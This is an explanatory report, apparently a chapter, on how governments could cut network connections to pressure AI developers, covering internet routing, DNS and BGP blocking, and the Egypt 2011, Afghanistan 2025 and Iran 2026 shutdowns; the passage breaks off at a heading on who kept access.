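# Cutting Network Connections as State Leverage over AI Developers

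## How an AI service reaches its users, and where a state can cut it

A network cutoff is the deliberate cutting of data connections to a country, a service or a facility. Governments usually do this by ordering telephone companies and internet providers to stop carrying traffic. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, by Hall, Aaron and colleagues, lists Myanmar in 2007 as one of the first widely reported cases. The ruling junta disconnected the network while its forces put down a rebellion. Governments have since done the same during wars, protests and school exams.

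AI developers depend on the same networks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their models in large data centers, and nearly all of their customers are elsewhere. A government that wanted such a company to withdraw a model or open it to inspection might therefore consider threatening to cut its connections. Whether the threat would work depends partly on which connections would stop working and what would keep running without them, and partly on whether the company would rather comply than bear the loss.

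### From a phone to a model and back

When a person in Madrid types a question into a chatbot whose model runs in a Texas data center, the phone's signal goes first to a local carrier. Carriers are companies that transport data for others, such as mobile operators, internet providers and owners of long-distance cable networks. The mobile operator owns or rents the masts and switches, and it needs the state's permission to use the airwaves. Hall and colleagues describe internet providers as frequent points of control because a government can easily list them, usually has clear jurisdiction over them, and can use them to identify each user's traffic. However, an order to Spanish carriers does not affect a user in Portugal.

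Before the phone can send the question, it needs the service's numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into that address. The phone sends the name to a resolver, a lookup server usually run by the carrier by default. DNS blocking tampers with this lookup. *DNS Blocking Revisited* (Aaron, 2026) lists three methods: the resolver can report that the name does not exist, return another machine's address, or return nothing. Users can get around all three with a public resolver such as Google's, as about 21% of users worldwide already do, or with a virtual private network, which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere. When Turkey blocked Twitter through DNS in March 2014, users evaded the block so easily that Twitter became more popular, according to Hall and colleagues, until Turkish providers blocked its numerical addresses instead.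 The companies that register names can also suspend a name, which stops it working worldwide, but a state can order this only if it has authority over the company.

The address often belongs to a content delivery network, a company with servers in many cities that accepts connections close to the user. Cloudflare, one of the largest, has a network in more than 330 cities and over 125 countries, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3*. Such a company can store copies of a news site's pages and deliver them itself, but it cannot do this for a chatbot's answer, which does not exist until the model has computed it. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) notes that the core processing stays on remote infrastructure, and that equipment near the user can only make data travel faster between the user and that infrastructure.

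OpenAI's voice service works similarly. It has to reach more than 900 million weekly users (Zhang and McDonald, 2026, *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale*). ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Delivers Low-Latency Voice AI for 900M Users* describes relays near users that forward packets to separate machines, which track each session. Many governments could order the relays on their own territory shut down. But a government would need authority over a delivery company as a whole to make it drop a customer everywhere.

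The request also has to cross from the Spanish operator's network into others. Interconnection is the physical and contractual joining of two networks so that they can exchange traffic. It happens at points of presence, which are sites where a network places equipment to connect to others. Many networks often rent space in the same building, so a state could also direct an order to the building's owner. In a small market, much of a country's traffic can depend on one building. Lagonsin reported that a power failure at one interconnection facility in Honduras in the third quarter of 2026 affected at least 11 major providers and cut national web traffic by 63% for about three hours.

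Networks find paths to one another through route announcements, which are Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) messages that tell other networks which addresses they can reach through the sender. Anthropic, for example, has its own registered network with a block of 512 addresses of the older, scarcer type, according to IPinfo's *Autonomous System details*. A state can cut a network at this level in two ways. It can have carriers withdraw the announcements, which leaves routers elsewhere with no path to the addresses. Or it can have carriers leave the announcements in place but drop the packets (forwarding-level discard), so that the network still looks connected from outside. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80% to 88% of Iran's address blocks were still announced during its 2022 and 2026 shutdowns.

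Discarding traffic also suits an order against a single company. Anthropic's documentation page *IP addresses* lists the fixed ranges at which the company's services receive connections, so that customers can set their firewalls. A carrier could use the same list to block those services. Anthropic does not appear to share these ranges with unrelated businesses, so the block would affect few others. Blocking affects far more people when many of them keep material behind one address. Hall and colleagues recount that China once dropped all traffic to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, for three days because of a single repository.

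Between cities and under the ocean, the request travels through optical fiber, which carriers offer in two forms. Usually the carrier attaches its own transmission equipment and sells capacity, so its engineers can end the service from a control room. The carrier can also lease or sell dark fiber, which is installed fiber without transmission equipment, and the customer attaches and runs its own equipment. The carrier then has no router in the path to reconfigure, so to obey an order to cut the connection it would have to send someone to unplug or cut the strands. If a developer owns the fiber outright, there may be no carrier to order.

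The cables end at an AI campus, a site with one or more large data centers built mainly to train and run AI models. Ownership there is often mixed. Carriers may own the fiber up to the building, a landlord may own the building, and the developer or a cloud company may run the routers inside. In a job advertisement for a network operations engineer, OpenAI describes working on its data-center network with service providers, hardware vendors and colocation partners, which rent out data-center space.

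An accident in July 2026 suggests how trouble at this end of the path affects users. OpenAI (2026) reported that a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Some users of ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex met errors or delays over nearly seven hours. Part of that time came from a second wave of disruption, which the provider's automated defenses against flooding attacks set off after the first recovery. Other users noticed nothing, as one would expect of a service that runs from several regions. The failure was not a complete cut, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a deliberate one.

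The model server performs inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with models from three providers and divided a simple exchange into four stages. A handshake opens the connection, the user's device uploads the prompt, there is almost no traffic for a long stretch, and then the response arrives. During the quiet stretch, the server splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in parallel. The model then generates its answer token by token, and the server returns it either in chunks or all at once.

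Text exchanges moved far less data than those with images, so a developer that kept a small fraction of its capacity after a partial cut could probably go on answering text questions even if its image services became unusable. The answer then travels back to Madrid, though not necessarily over the same cables, because each network chooses its own outgoing routes.

### Four kinds of order

The broadest order a state can give is for all carriers in the country to cut connections. This causes an internet shutdown, which affects a whole population or region. A developer whose data centers are abroad loses only its customers in that country. If its data centers are inside the country, it may lose its foreign customers too, but so may every other exporter of online services there.

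A state may instead order carriers to block one service or website, leaving the rest of the network working. How well such a targeted block works depends on the carriers. *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre, 2026) reports that each provider in Russia carries out the state's blocking orders independently, so the results vary from network to network. Even a thorough block normally affects only users inside the country. Aaron notes that governments often choose DNS blocking when they have no legal right or ability to take material off the internet and can only keep their own population from reaching it.

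An order about one facility would require carriers to disconnect a campus, or refuse to connect a new one, while the neighbors kept their service. Unlike a block in one market, such an order could affect customers in every country. It would have to cover every cable into the site, and it would achieve much less if the developer could move the work to another campus.

The state can also order the developer, rather than a network carrier, to cut off access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it had two Anthropic models taken offline. The company's staff then disable the model or turn customers away. Such an order can be far more precise than one given to a carrier. Encryption hides the content of requests, leaving outsiders only metadata such as packet sizes and timing, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. A carrier therefore cannot reliably separate requests for one model from requests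 for another at the same address. A government that wants to withdraw one model and leave the others running has to go to the developer.

### When a cutoff gives leverage

Leverage is the power to get something by threatening a loss. The threat works only if the target would lose more than the state, relative to what each can bear, and could end the loss by complying. A sum that a large government would hardly notice could bankrupt a company.

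There is some reason to think that online services respond to this kind of pressure. Hall and colleagues observe that services want as many customers as possible and may much prefer excluding some content or users to being shut down. Hall and colleagues also call full disconnection the crudest technique and the most effective. But it is rarely a long-term solution, and a government that uses it gives up the benefits of a global internet and angers citizens who see a loss of civil liberty. A company weighs the cost of complying against its daily loss multiplied by the number of days it expects the state to hold out. If it expects the state to give way within the week, it has little reason to comply first.

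The loss also has to fall on whoever can meet the state's demand. A national shutdown hurts shopkeepers and bank customers, who cannot withdraw an AI model. The state must also be demanding something. When Iraq turns off the internet during an exam, the government wants only to prevent cheating for an hour or so, and nothing that a student or a company offers will bring it back early. A state could likewise cut off an AI system purely to keep it from reaching anyone. It would not need leverage then, and its success would depend on how complete the cut was.

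### How often governments cut networks

Access Now's *Rising repression meets global resistance*, the yearly count by a digital rights organization and its partners, reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The latest increase is too small to mean much. Access Now first counted 296 shutdowns for 2024, according to TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* (2025), and its later revision of that figure added almost as many shutdowns as the increase from 2024 to 2025. The totals are also likely to be too low. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance*, a summary of the same data, attributes 20 shutdowns to Russia but notes signs of hundreds or thousands more that the group is still verifying.

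Cloudflare measures visible drops in traffic from any cause. It recorded 49 disruptions in the third quarter of 2026, Lagonsin reported. Governments ordered 19 of them, including 18 exam shutdowns in Iraq that lasted between 15 and 90 minutes. Power failures caused another 14.

Most shutdowns are short over longer periods too. In the dataset that Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre analyzed, 70.8% of shutdowns from 2019 to 2025 lasted a day or less, and 95.4% ended within 30 days. By contrast, the blocks on particular services that are still in force have a median age of more than 900 days. This is roughly what one would expect, since a state can block one foreign service for years without giving up the rest of the internet.

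Governments aimed almost all of these shutdowns at populations rather than companies. Armed conflict triggered 125 of the 313 that Access Now counted for 2025, and exams and protests triggered many others. Both trackers also count blocks on platforms, which do single out a company's product. But the long blocks on social media in Russia and Myanmar began within days of an invasion and a coup, which suggests that the governments mainly wanted to control what their own people could read and say. The definition behind the counts requires that a population or a location lose its communications, so they might never include a case where a government had one company's data center unplugged. North America, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is the only region for which Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre found no recorded shutdown.

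## Egypt 2011 and Afghanistan 2025: shutdowns withdrawn within days

Egypt's shutdown of January 2011 is probably the closest precedent for a national cutoff in a large market economy, because the government had to get several companies to disconnect. Protesters were calling for President Hosni Mubarak to resign, and by 25 January users were reporting that they could not reach Twitter. Late on 27 January most of the country went offline. Cowie (2011), in *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, named four big providers that lost their connections to the rest of the world: Link Egypt, Vodafone/Raya, Telecom Egypt and Etisalat Misr. The banks, schools, embassies and government offices that relied on them went offline too.

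The comparison with a market economy is imperfect. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, counted 51 networks that managed Egyptian addresses, but only a few large companies had international connections. Most or all of the undersea circuits led to one building, the Ramses Exchange, the main connection facility of the state-controlled telecommunications company. A private provider that defied the order could still have lost its foreign links there.

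### How Egypt's carriers went offline

At 20:00 GMT on 27 January (22:00 in Cairo), routers around the world had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. The first noticeable loss was at 20:24, when 15 blocks belonging to one provider disappeared. Over the next two hours the total lost rose to 236. The main cut began at 22:12. Roughly 2,500 blocks disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 23:30 only 176 remained.

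These records do not show how the order reached each company. Dainotti and colleagues conclude only that the key decisions were closely synchronized. The six largest networks dropped out at slightly different moments, which might suggest that each received a separate instruction, but the researchers warn against inferring the sequence of decisions from the sequence of withdrawals, because routers sometimes delay their messages and their clocks do not always match.

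Vodafone said the next day that the authorities had instructed all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas, that Egyptian law allowed the order, and that the company was obliged to comply. Vodafone had staff, masts and a license in Egypt, so it would have found it hard to refuse even if its lawyers had doubted that the order was legal. American carriers would comply with a similar order only if United States law gave the government a comparable power, or if they preferred not to fight the order.

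One provider, Noor, kept its connections much longer, for almost four days. Dainotti and colleagues, who leave the provider unnamed, found that all 83 of its address blocks stayed visible throughout. Observers guessed that the government had spared Noor because its customers included the stock exchange, the National Bank of Egypt and the Commercial International Bank, but nobody appears to have confirmed this. At 20:46 GMT on 31 January, Noor's blocks also disappeared, almost all at once. In *Connectivity status for Egypt*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Eubanks (2011) reported that the stock exchange's website seemed to have gone as well. Noor's support staff were telling customers in Cairo that it had technical problems and would need a few hours to fix them. If the government had been protecting the banks, it evidently now cared more about completing the shutdown.

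The fiber routes between Europe and Asia that cross Egypt kept working throughout the shutdown, according to Cowie, so the government did not cut off other countries' traffic. Blocks of the newer type of internet address (IPv6) also stayed visible, which Dainotti and colleagues think was more likely an oversight than disobedience. But the shutdown did some damage beyond its intended target. Egypt's telecommunications regulator ran the Arabic-script equivalent of .eg, and names under it became unavailable when the country went offline.

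Egypt's internet service returned on 2 February 2011. The first providers announced their routes again at 09:29 GMT, and more than 2,500 address blocks were back within half an hour. Most of the country had been offline for about five and a half days.

### Reading a shutdown from the outside

Dainotti and colleagues reconstructed these events from two main kinds of data. The first was the archive of route announcements that universities and internet registries collect from networks around the world. For each Egyptian address block, the team looked for the time when its routes disappeared from every collector and stayed absent. This method dates a withdrawal to within minutes, but it cannot detect when a network discards traffic while still announcing its routes.

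The second kind of data came from a network telescope at the University of California San Diego, a range of mostly unassigned addresses that makes up 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send traffic there, so what arrives is background noise. In 2011, much of it came from computers infected with a worm called Conficker, which tried addresses at random to find more computers to infect. Traffic from Egypt was normally steady, rising and falling each day as people turned their computers on and off. At about 22:32 GMT on 27 January it suddenly dropped, close to the time the routes disappeared. The researchers had to filter out replies from machines under attack, which can produce large spikes unrelated to a country's connectivity.

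Some Conficker traffic kept arriving during the shutdown. Part of it came from the blocks that were still visible. The rest probably came from networks whose routes had been withdrawn, which stops incoming traffic but not necessarily outgoing traffic. The worm could keep sending because it needed no instructions. By contrast, a centrally controlled network of infected computers began a huge coordinated scan on 31 January, and its Egyptian members joined only after the country was back online, apparently because they could not receive commands before then.

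The distinction would matter to a state that wanted to isolate an AI system completely. Withdrawing a data center's routes would stop it from serving customers, since an ordinary web connection needs packets to travel both ways, but the machines inside might still be able to send packets out. To ensure they couldn't, carriers would also have to drop the outgoing traffic or disconnect the line.

The cutoffs during Libya's uprising a few weeks later show why both kinds of data are necessary. In the longest one, in March 2011, every route announcement stayed up while the background traffic collapsed, because the authorities were filtering packets.

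### What Egypt's shutdown cost

The best-known estimate, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in February 2011, put the direct cost of Egypt's shutdown at a minimum of $90 million. The OECD multiplied the revenue that the blocked telecommunications and internet services would normally have earned, about $18 million a day, by five days. Those services accounted for roughly 3% to 4% of Egypt's economic output.

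The figure leaves out losses in other industries, including online commerce, tourism and call centers, which could easily have been larger. But it also counts all the carriers' revenue as lost, although some customers presumably paid their monthly fees anyway or made their calls later. The cost of the shutdown is also hard to separate from that of the uprising, which was keeping tourists away and shops closed. The estimate is mainly useful as a rough figure for what the carriers lost by obeying.

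There is little sign that the government got anything for this money. According to Dainotti and colleagues, the shutdown did not quell the protests and may have brought more people into the streets. The protests continued after service returned, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

### Afghanistan's regional bans

The Taliban began with partial cuts. On 15 September 2025, a spokesman for the governor of the northern province of Balkh announced that the Taliban's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, had suspended fiber internet there to "prevent vice". Cuts soon followed elsewhere, in as many as 15 provinces according to Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*. Madory (2025), in *Afghanistan Downs Internet to “Prevent Immorality”*, argued that the "immorality" was online education for women and girls, whom the Taliban had already shut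 out of schools and universities.

These bans were partial. IODA's *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025), an analysis by an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, found that mobile data mostly continued, though it was slower and more expensive. In Herat, the cuts came only at night for several days. In Kandahar, where Akhundzada lives, carriers reconnected key government offices, banks and customs posts within days, while most other users remained disconnected.

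Officials in Kabul tried to prevent a wider ban. Afghanistan International's *Taliban Leader’s Internet Shutdown Order Deemed Final* (2025) reported that talks with the leadership in Kandahar had failed by 17 September and that Akhundzada wanted a new company to supply internet to government offices and diplomatic missions. A delegation from the economy ministry, the finance ministry and the central bank then went to Kandahar to argue that their institutions could not operate without connections, according to unnamed sources in Afghanistan International's *Taliban Orders Nationwide Shutdown Of Fibre-Optic Internet In Afghanistan* (2025). The sources said Akhundzada replied that affairs had run smoothly without the internet under Mullah Omar, the Taliban's first leader, and that officials should find other methods.

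### The national cutoff

On 29 September the telecommunications regulator met the fiber providers and told them to disconnect every province until further notice. When company officials asked who had authorized this, the regulator's staff said it was a verbal order from Akhundzada and they had to carry it out. The companies did so within hours. The carriers Roshan, Etisalat, Afghan Wireless and Afghan Telecom warned their customers that they were suspending service on government orders.

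A source quoted in Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025) said the order had angered the communications ministry, and that officials hoped a cutoff on this scale would cause enough backlash to make the leadership reconsider. A carrier or ministry may therefore comply with a shutdown order without expecting it to last.

The main cut came shortly after 17:00 local time. Within 20 minutes the address space that Afghan networks announced had fallen by two-thirds, and it kept falling for another 90 minutes. At the end of the day, Belson found only eight small address blocks still visible, connected to the rest of the internet through a Pakistani carrier and an American company. Traffic from Kabul lasted about half an hour longer than traffic from other regions. The regional bans had spared mobile service, but the national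 cut also stopped phone calls because the mobile towers relied on the fiber.

The fullest account of the effects is *Out of reach* (2025), a briefing by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), whose staff interviewed 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occurred, but they cannot be used to estimate the total harm.

Cash machines stopped working, almost all banks closed, and transfers at home and from abroad halted. The cutoff fell at the end of the month, so some people also received their salaries late. One money exchanger estimated that his province had around 100 exchange shops, each with revenue of $100 to $350 a day. On those figures, the province's exchange shops would have lost between $20,000 and $70,000 over two days. A retailer of internet subscriptions lost about $1,500, and some retailers found afterwards that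 customers were reluctant to sign up for fiber again. A hotel that had been mostly full had received no guests by 7 October, almost a week after service returned. UNAMA's interviews suggest that a short cutoff can keep costing businesses money after it ends, because people no longer trust the connection.

Flights also stopped. CBS News (2025) reported that air traffic control systems went offline, and the Afghan airline Kam Air halted all operations until the third day. At the Zaranj border crossing with Iran, hundreds of loaded trucks waited because customs officers could not process their records.

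Aid workers were still responding to the 31 August earthquake in the east of the country. During the cutoff, heavy rain flooded some of the survivors' tents, and staff at the site could not reach their headquarters to ask for help. The people in those tents had nowhere to sleep for two days. Hospitals lost contact with suppliers, doctors and patients' families. A doctor in Badghis told UNAMA that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short of staff and could not call doctors in. A health worker in Zabul said three more children died because the hospital could not reach relatives who could fetch blood.

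The shutdown also harmed the state itself. The police resorted to high-frequency radio and motorcycle messengers, and officials could not process passports or identity documents. Some business owners got around the cut by traveling to the border to buy Iranian SIM cards, but this did not help banks or ministries.

### Why the Taliban restored service

Carriers restored the network at about 17:00 on 1 October, after 48 hours. The government gave no official reason for the cutoff or its end.

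One early explanation was that engineers had been replacing worn-out cables. The Associated Press reported this as a Taliban statement, then withdrew the story because the statement was false. It had come from a user whose name resembled that of the Taliban's official media group on WhatsApp. The Taliban's spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, also denied that repairs were the cause. Some later accounts still repeat the cable explanation, but it fits badly with the regulator's instructions to the carriers and the advance warnings to customers.

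A better-supported explanation is that the prime minister, Hasan Akhund, overruled the supreme leader. Afghanistan International's *Internet Restored On Prime Minister's Orders, Says Taliban Official* (2025) reported a Taliban official's statement that service had returned on Akhund's orders. According to a January 2026 BBC investigation, summarized by Asia-Plus (2026), senior figures including the interior, defense and communications ministers told Akhund that a long blackout would cripple banking and essential state services, and they took responsibility for defying the order. One expert called this nothing short of rebellion, according to Dawn's *Taliban leader's speech lays bare 'Kandahar vs Kabul' divide* (2026). Mujahid called the BBC's report unfounded. Much of the account rests on anonymous insiders, some of whom may have wanted the Kabul ministers to look powerful.

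Akhundzada may also have given way himself, under pressure at home and abroad. Some officials had reportedly hoped he would, and aid groups and the United Nations were calling for service to be restored. But there is no good evidence that he changed course, and two days is a short time for foreign pressure to work on a leader who rarely meets outsiders. A planned two-day demonstration would fit the 48-hour length, but it would not fit the announcement that service would stop until further notice or the rumors at the time of a month-long cut.

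If the account of the ministers' revolt is right, the harm from the shutdown mattered only because it fell on people who could reverse the order. The finance officials had failed to persuade Akhundzada with much the same argument before the cutoff, and the ministers succeeded by taking it to someone else.

### Are broad cutoffs too costly to keep up?

These two cases suggest, but do not prove, that no government can keep a whole country offline for long. The Afghan case supports this fairly well. Only about 30% of Afghans used the internet at the beginning of 2025, according to AFP's *'We are blind'* (2025), yet two days without a network stopped banks, airlines and much of the government. A richer and more connected country would probably suffer more, at least financially.

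Egypt is weaker evidence. If the OECD's figures are roughly right, the direct loss was 3% to 4% of output for less than a week, which a government fighting for its survival could probably have borne for longer. The government may have restored service because the shutdown had failed to clear the streets, leaving little reason to accept further losses. If the shutdown had been working, the government might have kept it going longer despite the same daily losses.

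Both shutdowns were also short, so they are not evidence of how often shutdowns last longer. Iran kept one going for 86 days, so governments don't always have to give up within a week or two. Many short shutdowns end because the exam or election that prompted them is over, regardless of what they cost.

The Taliban's regional bans suggest that a government can tolerate the loss of household fiber much longer than the loss of all service. In Balkh, traffic was still well below normal almost two weeks after the ban began, and in Baghlan the disruption lasted through the end of the month, except for a two-day break. Mobile service mostly continued in these provinces, and in some places the authorities let banks and government offices reconnect.

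A cutoff aimed at one AI developer would disrupt fewer people than a national shutdown. Banks, airports and ministries would stay connected, though any that relied on the developer's models could lose access to them. The developer therefore could not count on the state to back down within days, as it might if the whole country were offline. Neither case shows whether a company would give in. The carriers obeyed quickly, but they were carrying out the order rather than being its target, and neither government had offered to restore service in return for a concession.

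The Taliban have since tried to restrict access by other means. In June 2026 they ordered government staff to give up smartphones or face prison (Euronews, *Afghan government staff told to abandon smartphones or face prison sentence*, 2026). The ban also covered the police and the military, and soon spread to health care and education (Faizi, *Taliban declares war on smartphones*, 2026). Carriers don't have to disconnect anything to comply with it, so the banks and airports can keep running.

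## Iran and Russia, 2025-2026: cutting the outside while keeping chosen services

Iran cut its population off from the global internet twice in 2026, for 17 days and then for 86. It was probably able to stay disconnected so much longer than Egypt or the Taliban because it had spent more than a decade building a network that could run without the outside world, and because it let selected people and businesses keep their foreign connections. Russia has moved in a similar direction since 2025, mainly on its mobile networks.

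### One gateway and a domestic network

Nearly all data entering or leaving Iran passes through the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), a state carrier that the country's other operators depend on for international connections. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes one other gateway. It belongs to IPM, a research institute that set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s and still mostly serves universities. The state censors IPM's separate link abroad too. The paper also cites reports that the government has some form of control over every major operator. Iran's government can have TIC's engineers change the settings at the border, whereas Egypt's had to instruct several companies in 2011.

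The domestic part is the National Information Network (NIN). Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, recalls mapping an early version in 2012 with the researcher Collin Anderson. Iranian networks were exchanging traffic for addresses beginning with 10, a range that homes and offices everywhere use internally and that the public internet does not carry. Customers in Iran can reach a bank's server at such an address, but nobody abroad can connect to it. If TIC blocks foreign traffic, banks, ministries and domestic messaging apps can in principle keep working.

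### How the method changed from 2019 to 2025

Iran's first nationwide shutdown of this period came during the fuel-price protests of November 2019. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* found that providers disconnected at different times and by different means. Some withdrew their route announcements, as Egypt's providers had, while others kept announcing routes but discarded the traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that 85.1% of Iran's registered address blocks were visible from abroad before the shutdown, which is about normal because the country holds some blocks in reserve. The share fell to 62.3% on 20 November and 54.7% the next day, as about 440 blocks disappeared.

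During the 2022 protests, Iran's authorities instead cut mobile service at night, for around 100 hours over two weeks, and left fixed lines connected. According to IODA, they did this to limit the economic and political damage.

By June 2025, when it was at war with Israel, Iran no longer needed to withdraw routes to restrict international traffic. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) traced the interference to a centralized border gateway that falsified DNS answers, slowed connections and let only certain protocols through. International traffic fell by about 90%, according to Aceto and colleagues. Using another set of measurements, *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* also found fine-grained filtering rather than a total blackout, and some of the restrictions began before the shutdown and continued after it.

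As Madory points out, leaving the routes up lets the gateway discard most packets and still let through those of chosen users. Withdrawing the routes would make the network unreachable for everyone, including users the government favors.

### The January blackout

Protests over the cost of living began on 28 December 2025, and within days users in Tehran and several provincial cities reported slow or dead connections. On 8 January, at 11:42 UTC, TIC began withdrawing Iran's IPv6 routes. Few people would have noticed, since these routes carried less than 1% of the data entering the country. *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), by Filterwatch, a project that tracks Iranian censorship, argues that the aim was to push users onto the older IPv4 addresses, whose traffic the state's equipment inspects more easily.

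Ordinary traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC (20:00 in Tehran) and had almost stopped by 18:45. TIC then disconnected from some of its foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom. Even so, about 98% of Iran's IPv4 address space was still visible from outside.

This time the authorities also shut down the NIN, landline and mobile phone service, and the special SIM cards that give officials unfiltered internet access. IODA reported that Project Ainita, which studies Iran's networks, thought the shutdown looked rushed. Those SIM cards had kept working in 2025, so the government may not have intended to cut off its own officials.

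Service returned in stages, which is why accounts of the shutdown's length differ. IPM's universities got a few hours of connection on 9 January. Text messages came back around 15 January, some newsrooms and businesses on the 16th, and domestic apps for shopping and taxis on the 17th. Google Search followed, and most networks became reachable from abroad again between 25 and 27 January. Filterwatch concluded that the economic losses had made a total blackout unsustainable. That is plausible, but the government may simply have felt less threatened after security forces killed thousands of people during the shutdown.

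Iran's restored internet was filtered. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) lists the first categories that the authorities approved: government sites, selected news outlets, financial institutions, shopping and entertainment services, and some health and education platforms. In late January the state allowed foreign services including Google Search, Gmail, app stores, GitHub and ChatGPT, according to Aceto and colleagues. Instagram, Telegram and YouTube stayed blocked, and WhatsApp, which had generally worked before, was now blocked too. On 12 February traffic was still only 59% of its earlier level.

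ChatGPT was on the list, so a government that was trying to control what its people could read still treated a foreign AI service as something the country needed. A state that depended on a developer's models would presumably want a similar exception for itself before cutting that developer off.

### Satellite links and jamming

Virtual private networks were useless at the height of the January blackout, because they need a working connection. Some Iranians turned to Starlink, the satellite internet service of SpaceX, which now also develops AI. Aceto and colleagues estimated that activists had helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into Iran since 2022, or roughly one for every 1,800 people. Owning one is illegal, but volunteers shared their connections, and Filterwatch says this got thousands of people online.

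Starlink had neither a telecommunications license nor permission to use the radio spectrum in Iran. Since 2023, the Iranian government had been complaining about this to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. In November 2025 the agency's radio board strongly urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the United States for Starlink's registration, to have the unauthorized terminals disabled. But the board cannot enforce its decisions, and Starlink kept operating, Madory reported.

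The state therefore interfered with the signal. Heavy jamming began around 11 January. Terminals in some areas lost up to 80% of packets at times, while terminals elsewhere had little or no trouble. A recent law also treats using Starlink as espionage, which carries the death penalty. These measures did not stop some people from sending out messages and video by satellite, but there were so few terminals that nearly everyone else stayed offline anyway.

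### Measuring the second shutdown

American and Israeli airstrikes began on 28 February, and Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*, found that most traffic into Iran stopped at 07:06 UTC that day. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the shutdown from 1 March, when their scan data first showed the full collapse, and so count 86 days until service was restored on 26 May. New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* counts 88 days and calls the shutdown the longest in any country. Libya's 2011 blackout lasted longer, nearly six months according to Madory (2026) in *Iran’s Internet Blackout*, though Iran has about 15 times the population that Libya had then.

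Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka combined three kinds of evidence. They counted the machines in Iran that answered daily scans of the whole internet by the company Censys from January to June 2026, and used Turkey, which had no shutdown, as a comparison. They also used archived snapshots of route announcements from 2019 to 2026. They set up servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York, and from each one repeatedly tried to connect to one fixed address in every Iranian block, 4,417 addresses in all.

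Before the January shutdown, Censys scans found about 935,000 machines in Iran. The count fell to about 19,000 by 24 January. In the second shutdown it settled at 10,000 to 11,000, about 1% of normal. These counts can include machines that have stopped responding, because Censys keeps them on its list for up to 72 hours. On the worst day, 18 March, only around 3,700 were responding.

The route announcements hardly changed. On 3 March, when the country was almost entirely offline, 86.0% of Iran's registered address blocks were still visible, compared with 87.6% on 5 January. The gateway was discarding traffic at the forwarding level, as it had in 2022.

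The probes from the five cities got no answer from about 97% of the blocks. This alone is weak evidence of blocking, since the chosen address might have been vacant or behind a firewall. The results were also nearly identical from all five cities and stayed steady for weeks, which is better evidence. Then, within about 18 hours on 26 May, roughly 430 blocks changed for every city at the same time. The share of reachable blocks rose from about 2% to 10.5%, while the share with visible routes moved by 0.2 percentage points, so someone had evidently changed the settings at a central point.

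The start of the shutdown also appears to have been centrally controlled. In January the number of visible machines fell by 98.7% on state telecom networks, 95.5% on commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile infrastructure. These declines would probably have varied more if each company had acted on its own.

The scans could also mislead by overstating how many machines were online. After each restoration, the count of Iranian machines rose to about 3.6 times its level before January. When the researchers queried every address in 20 of the affected ranges, they kept receiving the same 46-byte reply, even from addresses that cannot belong to any device. Equipment at the gateway was generating these false replies. A government checking whether carriers had isolated a data center could be misled in similar ways if it relied on one kind of measurement.

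None of this shows what worked inside the country, because all three methods look from the outside and cannot see the NIN.

### Why some Iranian services never went down

A few Iranian services seemed unaffected by the second shutdown. Some of their machines were behind TIC and stayed reachable, mostly in mobile operators' core networks, hosting companies and the state's backbone, but others were never behind TIC.

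The clearest case is ArvanCloud, a content delivery and cloud company. Such companies often announce the same addresses from sites in many cities, so that each request goes to a nearby one. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that only about 2% of the paths foreign networks used to reach ArvanCloud crossed an Iranian gateway. A request from Frankfurt would normally end at an ArvanCloud site outside Iran, so its packets would not reach TIC and TIC could not discard them.

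Ten of the 15 address blocks belonging to SabaIdea, which runs the video sites Aparat and Filimo, went through TIC and were subject to the shutdown. The other five were also reachable through a British delivery network, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka note that TIC could not have blocked them without disrupting that network's other customers. Several other networks that appeared to survive the shutdown were foreign ones that location databases had placed in Iran.

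These cases mean only that people abroad could still reach equipment outside Iran, not that Iranians could still reach foreign sites. An AI company with a foreign delivery network would benefit little from this arrangement if its only data center were behind the gateway, because requests would still have to cross the gateway to reach the model.

### Who kept access

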